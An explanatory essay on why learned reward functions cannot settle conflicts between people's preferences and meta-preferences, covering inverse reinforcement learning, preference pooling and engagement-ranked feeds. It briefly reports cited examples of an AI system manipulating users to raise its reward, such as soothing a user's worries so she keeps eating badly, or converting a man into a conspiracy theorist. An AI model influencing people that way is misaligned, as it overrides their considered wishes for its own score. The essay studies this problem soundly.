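# Why a learned reward function cannot settle conflicts between preferences and meta-preferences

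## What are meta-preferences, and what does it mean to learn a reward function?

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences or way of making decisions. Philosophers and economists have written about them since the 1970s, largely to make sense of addiction, weakness of will and moral commitment. They also matter in artificial intelligence, because many systems get their goals from people. In reward learning, software infers a scoring rule, called a reward function, from what people do, choose, rate or say, and a system then acts to maximize the score. A person who wants something and also wishes not to want it gives evidence of both attitudes, and the software has to infer a single set of scores from that evidence.

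A woman lies in bed past midnight watching short videos on her phone, though she works in the morning. Each time a clip ends, she lets the next one play. She says she wishes she did not want to keep watching, and she means it. At noon the next day, she sets up a late-evening screen lock that she can dismiss with a button.

Her choice at midnight to watch another video instead of sleeping expresses a first-order preference, which is a preference between things in the world. What she says expresses a meta-preference, because it is about her wanting the video. Endorsement is a person's approval or disapproval of one of their own preferences, and she disapproves of this one. The lock could express either kind of preference. She may have set it because at noon, with no video in front of her, she prefers sleep, or because she wishes to be rid of the craving. She may have chosen a lock she can bypass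 because she wanted that option, or because the phone offers no other kind.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes the two usual ways of finding out what somebody prefers. Economists often infer revealed preferences from people's choices, while philosophers and some social scientists ask people for their stated preferences. Both methods have known faults. People choose with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate, and they may report their preferences dishonestly or answer differently when the wording changes. In the woman's case, the two methods give opposite answers about the video.

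### Where the idea comes from

The terms used in this discussion come from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", and course notes from Pomona College set out their definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference between the last two with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

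Frankfurt then compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug, wants not to crave it, and takes it anyway. He can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires, but it never occurs to him to care which one he acts on. Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions make someone a person, and that animals and small children lack them. Later in the article, he adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would take the drug whatever he thought of it. A log of drug-taking would look the same for all three men, although one hates what he is doing, one approves, and one has no view.

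The woman with the phone resembles the unwilling addict, at least in what she says. Her remark alone shows only a second-order desire, the wish that the craving were gone. The lock is some evidence of a second-order volition too, since its purpose is to stop her from acting on the craving.

Frankfurt wrote about desires, which take one object at a time, whereas a preference compares alternatives. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, carried the idea over to preferences in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). Ji (2024), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, credits Jeffrey with the first formal illustration, a heavy smoker with two preferences. With "≻" for "is preferred to", they are:

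smoking ≻ abstaining

(abstaining ≻ smoking) ≻ (smoking ≻ abstaining)

The top line shows how the smoker ranks two actions, and the bottom line shows that he would prefer to rank them the other way. The lines don't contradict each other, because the first is a preference between actions and the second is a preference between ways of ranking them.

Ji, an economist, distinguishes two meanings of "preferring a preference". Someone may prefer to behave as if they had a different preference, or may wish for a different state of mind. For example, a killer who has decided not to kill can still wish that he no longer wanted to. If the woman's lock had no dismiss button, she would behave like a person who prefers sleep, but she might still lie in the dark wanting the next video, when the wish she voiced was to stop wanting it.

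The economist Amartya Sen arrived at higher-order rankings by criticising economic theory. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he writes that the theory gives a person one preference ordering, which is supposed to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices. He asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006), and adds that a man with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

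Sen's remedy is a meta-ranking, or a ranking of rankings. Someone could rank the same set of possible actions by their welfare, which includes the pleasure and pain they feel on other people's behalf, or by their narrow self-interest, which leaves that sympathy out. They could also rank the actions according to their actual choices or the demands of some morality. A meta-ranking based on a moral code might put the ranking that morality demands first, followed by the person's actual choices, welfare, and narrow self-interest. This is more informative than naming only the best ranking, because it also shows how the others compare. A meta-ranking may be incomplete, and it need not concern morality. Sen also applies the idea to people who wish they liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less.

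A reward function is close to what Sen criticized. It ranks every option in a single order and gives a number for how far apart they are.

### Kinds of meta-preference

Some meta-preferences are preferences not to be influenced in a certain way. The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, which sketches how an AI system might model them, uses the term "unendorsed factor" for something that pushes a person towards a decision and that the person would rather not have. Prejudice is the standard example. Franklin and colleagues mention people with sexist or racist instincts who desire not to have them. An unendorsed factor need not be a temptation. In a passage that the post *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces, the psychologist Keith Stanovich describes people who recoil from a disfigured stranger after a lifetime of dedication to diversity and inclusion. They reject this reaction, which happens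 without their enjoying it or giving in to it.

Other meta-preferences are preferences for one's decisions to have a certain property, such as consistency. *Learning (meta-)preferences* illustrates this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Offered apple or blueberry pie, he orders apple. When the waitress returns to say that there is also cherry pie, he switches to blueberry. Most people, whichever pie they prefer, would not want an option they don't take to reverse their choice between the other two.

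People also want to be a certain sort of person, and Franklin and colleagues note that they may want this even when it makes them worse off. For example, a man who wants to be generous may give away more than he enjoys giving. He is trying to match his idea of a generous person. He has no bias that he wants removed, and his choices may be perfectly consistent.

These kinds overlap. The woman ranks sleep above the video at noon but below it at midnight. One can call this inconsistency over time, or say that the late hour influences her in a way she disowns; *Learning (meta-)preferences* makes the same point about time-inconsistency in general. Authors also count the levels differently. That post puts the wish for consistency on the same level as the wish to be free of prejudice, one step above ordinary preferences. Franklin and colleagues suggest that the desire for consistency in one's ethics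 is a third-order preference, one step higher, because it concerns how a person resolves conflicts lower down. They also use a separate name, "preference-change preferences", for preferences about how one's preferences come about. The woman might not mind liking short videos but still mind that she came to like them through a technique she could not notice. These labels don't establish whether a higher level has any authority over a lower one.

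### Learning a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function by hand. The function assigns a number to each situation or action, and software searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. The woman's policy includes "when a clip ends after midnight, let the next one play" and "at noon, set the lock".

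Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, inferring the reward from the policy. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) summarise the method in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The engineer observes behaviour and assumes that it comes from an "expert policy", one that is optimal for some unknown reward function. The engineer then looks for a reward function whose optimal policy reproduces the behaviour, exactly or closely enough.

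Many reward functions will pass that test. An extreme example is the function that gives zero to everything, which makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Researchers therefore add criteria for choosing among reward functions. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, some look for a reward function whose best policy matches the expert's in certain measurable features of behaviour, and others use measures of entropy, which in effect favour explanations with no more assumptions than the data require. These are sensible ways to choose among explanations of behaviour, but they don't take into account what the person endorses. Engineers can also drop the assumption that the person acts optimally, but they then need a planner, which is a model of how the person's reward function leads to their behaviour, including their mistakes.

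A different approach starts from comparisons. People see two items, such as two videos or two answers from a chat assistant, and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, a program that takes an item and returns a number, so that the numbers account for the picks. The usual link between numbers and picks, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is a formula for the probability that a person chooses A over B:

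P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two items, and exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If the rewards are equal, each item has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises A's chance to about 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to about 95%.

In training, the picks are known and the rewards are not, so a program adjusts the rewards until the formula makes the recorded picks as probable as possible. Suppose the woman faces the same choice on ten nights and picks another video over sleep on nine of them. The best-fitting rewards put the video about 2.2 above sleep, because a gap of that size gives a 90% chance that she picks the video. The tenth night, when she went to sleep, counts as chance variation. Since a reward model computes its number from the content of an item,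 it can also score videos that nobody has compared. Engineers then train a policy to score highly on the reward model.

The main reason engineers want software to learn a reward function rather than copy what a person does, according to the post *What is ambitious value learning?*, is that imitation can at best match human performance. A perfect imitation of the woman would play the next clip after midnight. A system that knew what people care about, and was better than they are at achieving it, could do more for them than they could do for themselves. An explicit reward function should also be more useful in new settings, where a record of past behavior may offer little guidance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent separate values as separate components of the reward so that a system can keep acting on them as conditions vary.

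To do better than a person, however, a system needs a view about which of that person's actions were mistakes. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, the post's author calls such a view a "mistake model". Responding to a proposal that a system should rely on what people say about how they want their lives to go, the author replies that its mistake model is that anything people do could be mistaken except what they say on that subject. An engineer who applied this model to the woman would trust what she said over what she did with her thumb.

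### Two questions about the same person

The identification question is which preferences and meta-preferences a person has. For the woman, it divides into smaller questions. How much does she enjoy the videos? Does she really want the craving gone, or does she say so because people are supposed to? Would she be content if she still had the craving but didn't act on it? These are factual questions about her, so the answers can be wrong.

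The priority question is which of those preferences should count, and how much, when they conflict. Reward learning can hide the step from one question to the other. *Learning (meta-)preferences* gives the example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from a person whom the designers model as knowing the true reward function and wanting to maximise it. Real people do not fit that description. The machine could therefore conclude that their true preferences are the revealed ones or the stated ones, and either conclusion would look like a finding about the person. The post identifies nothing in the design that favours one over the other.

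Two of the woman's friends could agree on every answer to the identification question. Both know that she enjoys the videos, that she sincerely wishes she did not want them, and how strongly she feels about each. Yet one would remove the lock's dismiss button, while the other would tell her to delete the lock and stop feeling guilty.

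## What does reward learning do when preferences and meta-preferences conflict?

The two friends might hope that a reward function could simply hold both of the woman's attitudes. It can, provided that the situations it scores include her mind. Software that records only whether a video is playing has to give the same score to a night when she watches happily and a night when she watches and hates wanting to. If it also records whether she has the craving, an engineer can write:

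reward = enjoyment − c × craving

Here "craving" is 1 on a night when she has it and 0 otherwise, and c is how much her wish to be rid of it counts. Suppose sleeping gives her 1 on any night, and watching gives her 2 with the craving and 0 without it. On a night with the craving, watching scores 2 − c and sleeping scores 1 − c, so watching scores higher by 1 however large c is. The meta-preference affects the choice only if the system can remove the craving. Then she sleeps and the night scores 1, which is more than 2 − c whenever c is above 1. This term rewards the system for changing her so that she no longer has the craving, but not for helping her resist it.

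The engineer could instead subtract c only when she acts on the craving, which is closer to what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. A lock with no dismiss button would then raise the score, again if c is above 1. Both formulas are fair readings of "I wish I didn't want this", but somebody still has to pick c.

A system with a reason to change her may change her view of the craving rather than the craving itself. If the penalty applies only while she minds the craving, persuading her that late-night videos are harmless removes the penalty just as curing the craving would. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. A user with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her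 worries works better than encouraging good habits, so she ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues let a person's reward function depend on their "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. They argue that treating this state as part of the situation and keeping a single reward function does not by itself settle conflicts. The single function might score each moment by the attitudes the person has at that moment, but that is a substantive choice and can go badly. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. The first exposure scores −100 because he doesn't want it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. By the third exposure, converting him has a higher total score than leaving him alone. Alternatively, the single function might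 leave open which attitudes do the scoring, in which case the conflict remains unresolved.

Carroll and colleagues also observe that one can keep Bob's numbers and change the story around them so that the influence looks desirable, so the numbers alone don't determine which of his attitudes should count. They compare eight rules for choosing whose evaluations to use. Each either risks encouraging influence that people would object to or makes the system so cautious that in many settings it does nothing. One rule fixes a single "privileged" reward function, and they note that picking it is a normative decision.

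### Counting one of the choices as an error

Most reward learning leaves the person's mind out and works from choices. The usual model is noisy rationality, on which people take better actions more often, with some chance variation. For two options this is the Bradley–Terry formula, which an engineer can run backwards:

reward gap = ln(share of nights she watches ÷ share of nights she sleeps)

Suppose the woman watches on 7 nights out of 10. The reward gap is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about +0.85 in the video's favor. The less frequent choice always counts as the error, whatever she thinks of it, so her three nights of sleep are errors. If she had slept on seven nights, the watching would have counted as the error instead.

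Treating mistakes as noise is reasonable when they are random, but people repeat their mistakes. Rohin Shah, who has tried to learn human biases from data, discussed this problem in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. If someone makes the same mistake every time, a noisy-rationality model can reconcile their behavior with their true reward only as a coincidence, like a coin landing tails on every toss. Under that model, it is more likely that they wanted the result.

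Steinhardt and Evans give an example of procrastination in which someone has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The software has to infer how much she values finishing. A perfectly rational person would do the task immediately or never, so after six days of waiting, the noisy-rationality model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she finishes on the ninth day, the estimate returns to about where it began, because the model now treats all her behavior as noise. A model that allows for impatience never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

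An engineer who checks only predictions may miss such an error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99% of her days. Likewise, a gap of +0.85 predicts the woman's nights well whether she loves the videos or despises herself for watching them.

Engineers can instead specify the bias in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) begins with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. It models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. For the woman, let k be 1 and count time in half-days. Watching is worth 6 at midnight, and being rested is worth 10 the following noon. At midnight she compares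 6 with 10 ÷ 2 = 5 and watches. Twelve hours earlier, at noon, she compares 6 ÷ 2 = 3 with 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 and favors sleep, so she sets the lock.

The model explains both choices with one pair of values, and since 10 is more than 6, sleep counts as her preference and watching as a lapse. This follows from the modeler's earlier decision to treat the undiscounted values as what she wants and the discounting as a defect. Another modeler could accept the same equations and conclude that she cares more about the present, and that at midnight the video is worth more to her.

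Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason the way their software does. They showed people maps of walkers heading for a vegetarian cafe. One walker passes a donut store and ends up at the store, while another takes a longer route and reaches the cafe. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of these walks, knowing that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the cafe before. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation highest. In the second experiment, which withheld that background, 31 people explained one walk and 40 explained the other. They came up with more reasons for the walks, and false beliefs or ordinary preferences ranked above temptation as explanations.

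In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker end up at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. The software gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people agreed. A model without temptation would have inferred a preference for donuts. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. The walker is also fictional, so the experiments can only compare the software's inferences with onlookers' guesses, not with the walker's true preferences. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than other people's guesses.

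Hyperbolic discounting also covers only conflicts in which a smaller reward comes sooner. It does not cover Stanovich's example of people who recoil from a disfigured stranger, because they are not being impatient. To treat their reaction as a mistake, an engineer would have to name another bias, and would again be deciding that the reaction is a bias.

### Assuming that the person knows what she wants

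*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a teacher, whereas the methods so far treat her as someone to watch. It describes a game between a person and a robot in which a fixed quantity θ determines the reward function. At the start, only the person sees θ. Both receive the same reward, so the robot gains by working out θ and the person gains by revealing it.

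In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. A person makes two items, then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth only 1.00, but the person should still make one of each. If she made two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while the mixed batch is worth 50. A robot that understands the game can infer from her slightly worse choice that it should make the mixed batch.

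This improves on treating every odd choice as noise, but each message is about a θ that the person already knows and that never changes. The game has no way to represent both the woman's lock and her midnight viewing as sincere, so if one is taken to reveal θ, the other counts as a lapse.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally. They kept the assumption that she has full information about the reward, and their faster method depends on it. Their robot could therefore allow for mistakes in how she pursues what she wants, but not for her being divided about it.

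### Pooling choices and answers

Engineers who have both behavior and answers can put them in the same file. Suppose that an app also asks the woman ten times, at calm moments during the day, whether she favors watching or sleeping that night. She picks watching once. Taken alone, her answers give a gap of ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or −2.20, which is strongly for sleep. The result of combining them depends on how many records of each kind there are:

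| Records in the file | Picks for the video | Learned gap | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nights | 7 of 10 | +0.85 | Video |
| 10 answers | 1 of 10 | −2.20 | Sleep |
| 10 nights and 10 answers | 8 of 20 | −0.41 | Sleep |
| 20 nights and 10 answers | 15 of 30 | 0 | Neither |
| 30 nights and 10 answers | 22 of 40 | +0.20 | Video |

In every row, the woman watches on 70% of nights and picks watching in 10% of her answers. If s is the share of records that come from nights, the pooled share for the video is 0.7s + 0.1(1 − s), which exceeds one half when s exceeds two thirds. A phone can log every night automatically, while each answer takes some of her time, so an engineer who collects whatever is available will probably pass that point. The engineer could give each answer more weight. With thirty nights and ten answers, a weight of 1.5 per answer produces a tie, and any larger weight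 favors sleep. Whoever picks the weight, or leaves it at one, therefore decides whether her nightly choices or her answers take priority.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied this kind of pooling in general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. For the woman, the hidden context is whether a record comes from midnight or a calm moment in the day. They proved that standard preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. With two options, this is a majority vote.

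Adding a third option can reverse the order in which reward learning ranks the other two, even if the person never ranks the third option first. Suppose that 60% of the records come from midnight, when the woman always ranks the video first, sleep second and a podcast third. The other 40% come from the day, when she ranks sleep first, the podcast second and the video last. If the file contains only comparisons between the video and sleep, the video wins 60% of the time and gets the higher reward, by 0.41. Now suppose the podcast is added and every pair is compared equally often. The video still beats each of the others 60% of the time. But sleep beats the video 40% of the time and the podcast every time, for an average of 70%, so sleep now gets the higher reward, by about 0.3.

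Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each item. In chatbot data where some raters had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, these ranges revealed where the two goals conflicted. For the woman, a wide range could mark the late-night video as disputed, but an engineer would still need a rule for disputed items. Siththaranjan and colleagues penalized chatbot answers on which the goals diverged, which made the reward model much less likely to favor answers to prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Such caution makes sense when one of the goals is avoiding harm, but it is less clear what the cautious choice would be between the woman's enjoyment of the video and her wish not to want it.

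Pooling also assumes that her choices at night and her answers during the day address the same question. At midnight she chooses between a video and sleep. During the day, she may be saying which of the two she favors at the time she answers, which is a first-order preference that changes with the time. Or she may be saying which of them she would like to want. In that case, like Jeffrey's smoker, she isn't contradicting herself, and an engineer who pools the two records treats her wish as evidence against her preference. Keeping the records apart and learning two reward functions avoids this, but a system that can do only one thing at midnight still has to follow one of the functions or combine them.

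### Learning the mistakes from data

If naming a bias builds in the modeler's opinion, an obvious alternative is to learn the bias too. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, the process that turns a person's reward into behavior. An impossibility theorem shows that the planner and the reward cannot both be learned from behavior without further assumptions, because any reward fits any behavior given a suitable planner. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the engineer already knows the person's reward on some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

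They tested these ideas on simulated people moving around small grids, some of them rational and others tempted, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident. They measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward function. Assuming everyone was optimal gave 67% on average, and assuming noisy rationality gave 80%. The learned planner reached about 90% when the engineer knew some rewards, and 86% when it started from near-optimal behavior. Without known rewards or that starting point, it got about 3%, no better than guessing.

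Learning also gave worse results when the simulated person was perfectly rational. An exact planner scored 98.1%, and the network only about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, at least until networks could plan more accurately. Better networks could reduce the loss, but they would still need the assumptions. Software that starts by assuming near-optimal behavior has little reason to treat something the woman does on seven nights out of ten as a mistake.

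Knowing some of the woman's rewards would help more, and Filan suggested one way to get them. Experimenters can pay people in lottery tickets, since two tickets are exactly twice as good as one for anybody who wants to win. This works because nobody has conflicting preferences about winning. But to learn which of the woman's nights are lapses, the engineer would need some nights on which everyone already agreed about what she really wanted.

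Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions vary continuously, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's true behavior and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction is contrived, though, because it distorts behavior at exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition, the expected error is at most proportional to the distance between the model and the person's behavior. Roughly, the condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never moves someone from chocolate to vanilla.

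Their experiments support the more hopeful result. They simulated impatience and mistaken beliefs about how the world works, and collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The inferred reward improved as the model came closer to how people really played. This assumes that there is one true reward to infer. In Lunar Lander, it was the position of the landing pad, and presumably none of the ten players wished that they did not want to land. In the woman's case, the disagreement is about which reward is the true one, and a more accurate model of how she behaves at night doesn't settle that.

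### People who are still learning

The woman's choices may also change as she finds out what late nights do to her. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) showed that such changes can be informative. If two buttons are each equally likely to produce an apple or a banana, someone who knows this has no reason to favor either button, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. But a beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again reveals that she likes apples. Software can infer this only if it models her as a beginner. In a test with 25 possible rewards, treating a learner as someone with settled habits did only slightly better than picking a reward at random.

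Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worked out what software can and cannot guarantee in such cases. One of their models uses regret, the reward a learner loses by not taking the best action throughout. They assume only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. Software can then find the best action simply by naming whatever the learner did last. If rewards run from 0 to 1, its total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1.

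No method is guaranteed to recover how much better the chosen action is. Someone who always picks the same option may value only that option or may value all of them equally, and the record of choices would be the same either way. This is a problem for weighing a preference against a meta-preference, which requires knowing the strength of each and not only an ordering.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by assuming that the learner is noisily rational about her current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate approaches the truth fast enough. If the engineer also knows how noisy her choices are, software can recover the sizes by counting how often she has chosen each option and taking logarithms, with an average error that shrinks over time. For the woman's ten nights, with the same noise level as before, this method gives +0.85, the same as ordinary noisy rationality.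 If she keeps watching 70% of the time for years, the estimate will stay there. Under the guarantee, it will count as close to her true reward, because the guarantee depends on the assumption that people's choices settle on what they really value.

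## What happens when feeds and chat assistants learn from clicks and ratings?

Companies that run social media feeds also assume that people's choices show what they value. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and spending at least two minutes on a post. TikTok's software reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe both systems in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* and call this approach optimizing for revealed preferences.

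*Recommended Selves* (2026) objects that a system with only clicks and ratings cannot distinguish between people with different second-order desires. Suppose two users have identical records, mostly short clips with an occasional documentary. One thinks clips are a waste of time and would rather get documentaries. The other thinks both are a waste of time and would rather get language lessons, which have never appeared in her feed. The system will recommend the same things to both users.

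Platforms also have signals other than engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that many of these platforms already predict users' answers to survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, and engagement still dominates ranking, much as the woman's nights outweighed her answers once the file contained enough nights.

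### Comparing feeds with what users say

Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what 806 of its users said they wanted. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter.

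Overall, users rated the ranked posts slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political posts less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked posts also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards a political out-group (0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a ranking can keep people on a site longer while showing them political posts that they say they want less.

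The differences in what people wanted were small, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in an earlier national survey. Their answers also express first-order preferences, because the question was about posts. Someone can say they want angry posts and still wish they didn't want them.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each person had said they most wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's ranking, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Posts attacking those opponents remained about as common. Readers who wanted to see fewer opponents got what they asked for, but this may not be what a designer hoping for better public debate wanted. The researchers then added a rule of their own, which was not based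 on readers' answers, to break ties against hostile posts. With that rule, the feed no longer tilted towards the reader's own side.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values rather than about individual posts. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They compared those labels with each person's stated values on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from the accounts people followed scored 0.30, but the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts scored −0.15.

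Replies may explain part of the difference. Likes and reposts agreed with people's values, scoring between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the type of engagement. Replies scored only 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If replies had that weight and all other engagement had the same weight as a like, replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total.

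The engagement records come from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues note that their explanation still needs a causal test. If they are right, part of the problem is identifying what users want from what they do. A user who argues with a post may fully approve of her own reply, and X would be mistaken to count that reply as a request for more posts like that one.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the choices and stated preferences of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react instinctively. They also divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them more. In interviews, 20 of them then arranged a feed for a fictional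 user. These feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than random orderings did.

Kim and colleagues counted a participant as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that kind of post no more than one coin. An even split would be 1.25 coins per post, so a participant who gave one coin had hardly rejected that kind of post. The researchers wanted to interview people with a gap, so they excluded the four without one, and the interviews can't show how common gaps are. Participants also arranged feeds based on what they thought someone else should see, which may differ from what they would want for themselves.

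### Recommending what people would ideally read

An earlier experiment came closer to testing meta-preferences. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes an ideal preference as one a person desires to hold. The researchers asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various articles and how much they would ideally want to, and trained a model to predict each answer. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts. The researchers then recommended one article to each participant, chosen to fit the person's predicted actual preferences, chosen to fit their predicted ideal preferences, or picked at random.

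The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. For example, the actual-preference system was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal, and the ideal-preference system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips. Apart from the share who chose the article, the results are averages on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
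|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had not chosen it, so the lower rows don't come only from willing readers. But they cover only one article per person, which is too little to show whether people would keep using a service that recommends what they ideally want.

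The paper's title equates feeling better off with being better off. Someone who cared more about enjoyment could use the same table to argue for the paternity scandal. The two measures may also be less independent than they look. A person who thinks she ought to read finance tips will probably report that reading them did her good, whether or not she saves any money.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used…*, argue against relying on clicks by contrasting revealed preferences with considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Someone who deplores online outrage but clicks on it may be underestimating the long-term harm, may have nothing better to click on, or may be giving in to an impulse. Better information or a wider selection could resolve the conflict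 in the first two cases without anyone overruling the person. These remedies would probably not help the woman with the phone, who already knows what harm the videos do her and that she could sleep instead.

They also point out that some preferences have no corresponding click. A person may want public debate to go well, but nothing she can do on a feed shows this. They propose that users describe their goals to a language model, which then finds suitable content.

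*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a related system for X. Users give weights to basic values, a language model labels posts for those values, and software reorders the feed to match. The first experiment tested whether people could tell the reordered feed from X's usual one. This tests whether the software follows the chosen values, but people could tell the feeds apart without preferring the new one.

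### A model with two utilities

Recommending only what people ideally want can fail because they may not choose it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes how one of its authors ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched. The author finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight.

Their model gives every option two utilities, which are numbers for how much it offers the person. Enrichment is the value that the person really wants from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. A weight λ between 0 and 1 determines how they combine:

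choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The person picks the available option with the highest choice score. The options include whatever she could do away with the platform, such as sleeping. Suppose that λ is 0.25 for the woman, a typical value in the simulations that Anwar and colleagues ran, and that her options have these values:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
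|---|---|---|---|
| Short clip | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Documentary | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Recorded lecture | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Sleep | 6 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Gambling app | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

On a night when her alternative is sleep, she will watch the clip or the documentary if the system recommends it, gaining 2 from the clip or 4 from the documentary. Recommending the lecture is best for her, because she finds it so dull that she goes to sleep instead and gains 6.

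On another night, she isn't sleepy and would otherwise open the gambling app. The lecture doesn't stop her from gambling, so she gains 0 from it, while the documentary is tempting enough to keep her off the app and still gives her 4. If the system can't tell whether she is sleepy, the lecture's average gain is 6 multiplied by the fraction of nights when she is, compared with 4 for the documentary. The documentary is therefore better unless she is sleepy on more than two thirds of nights.

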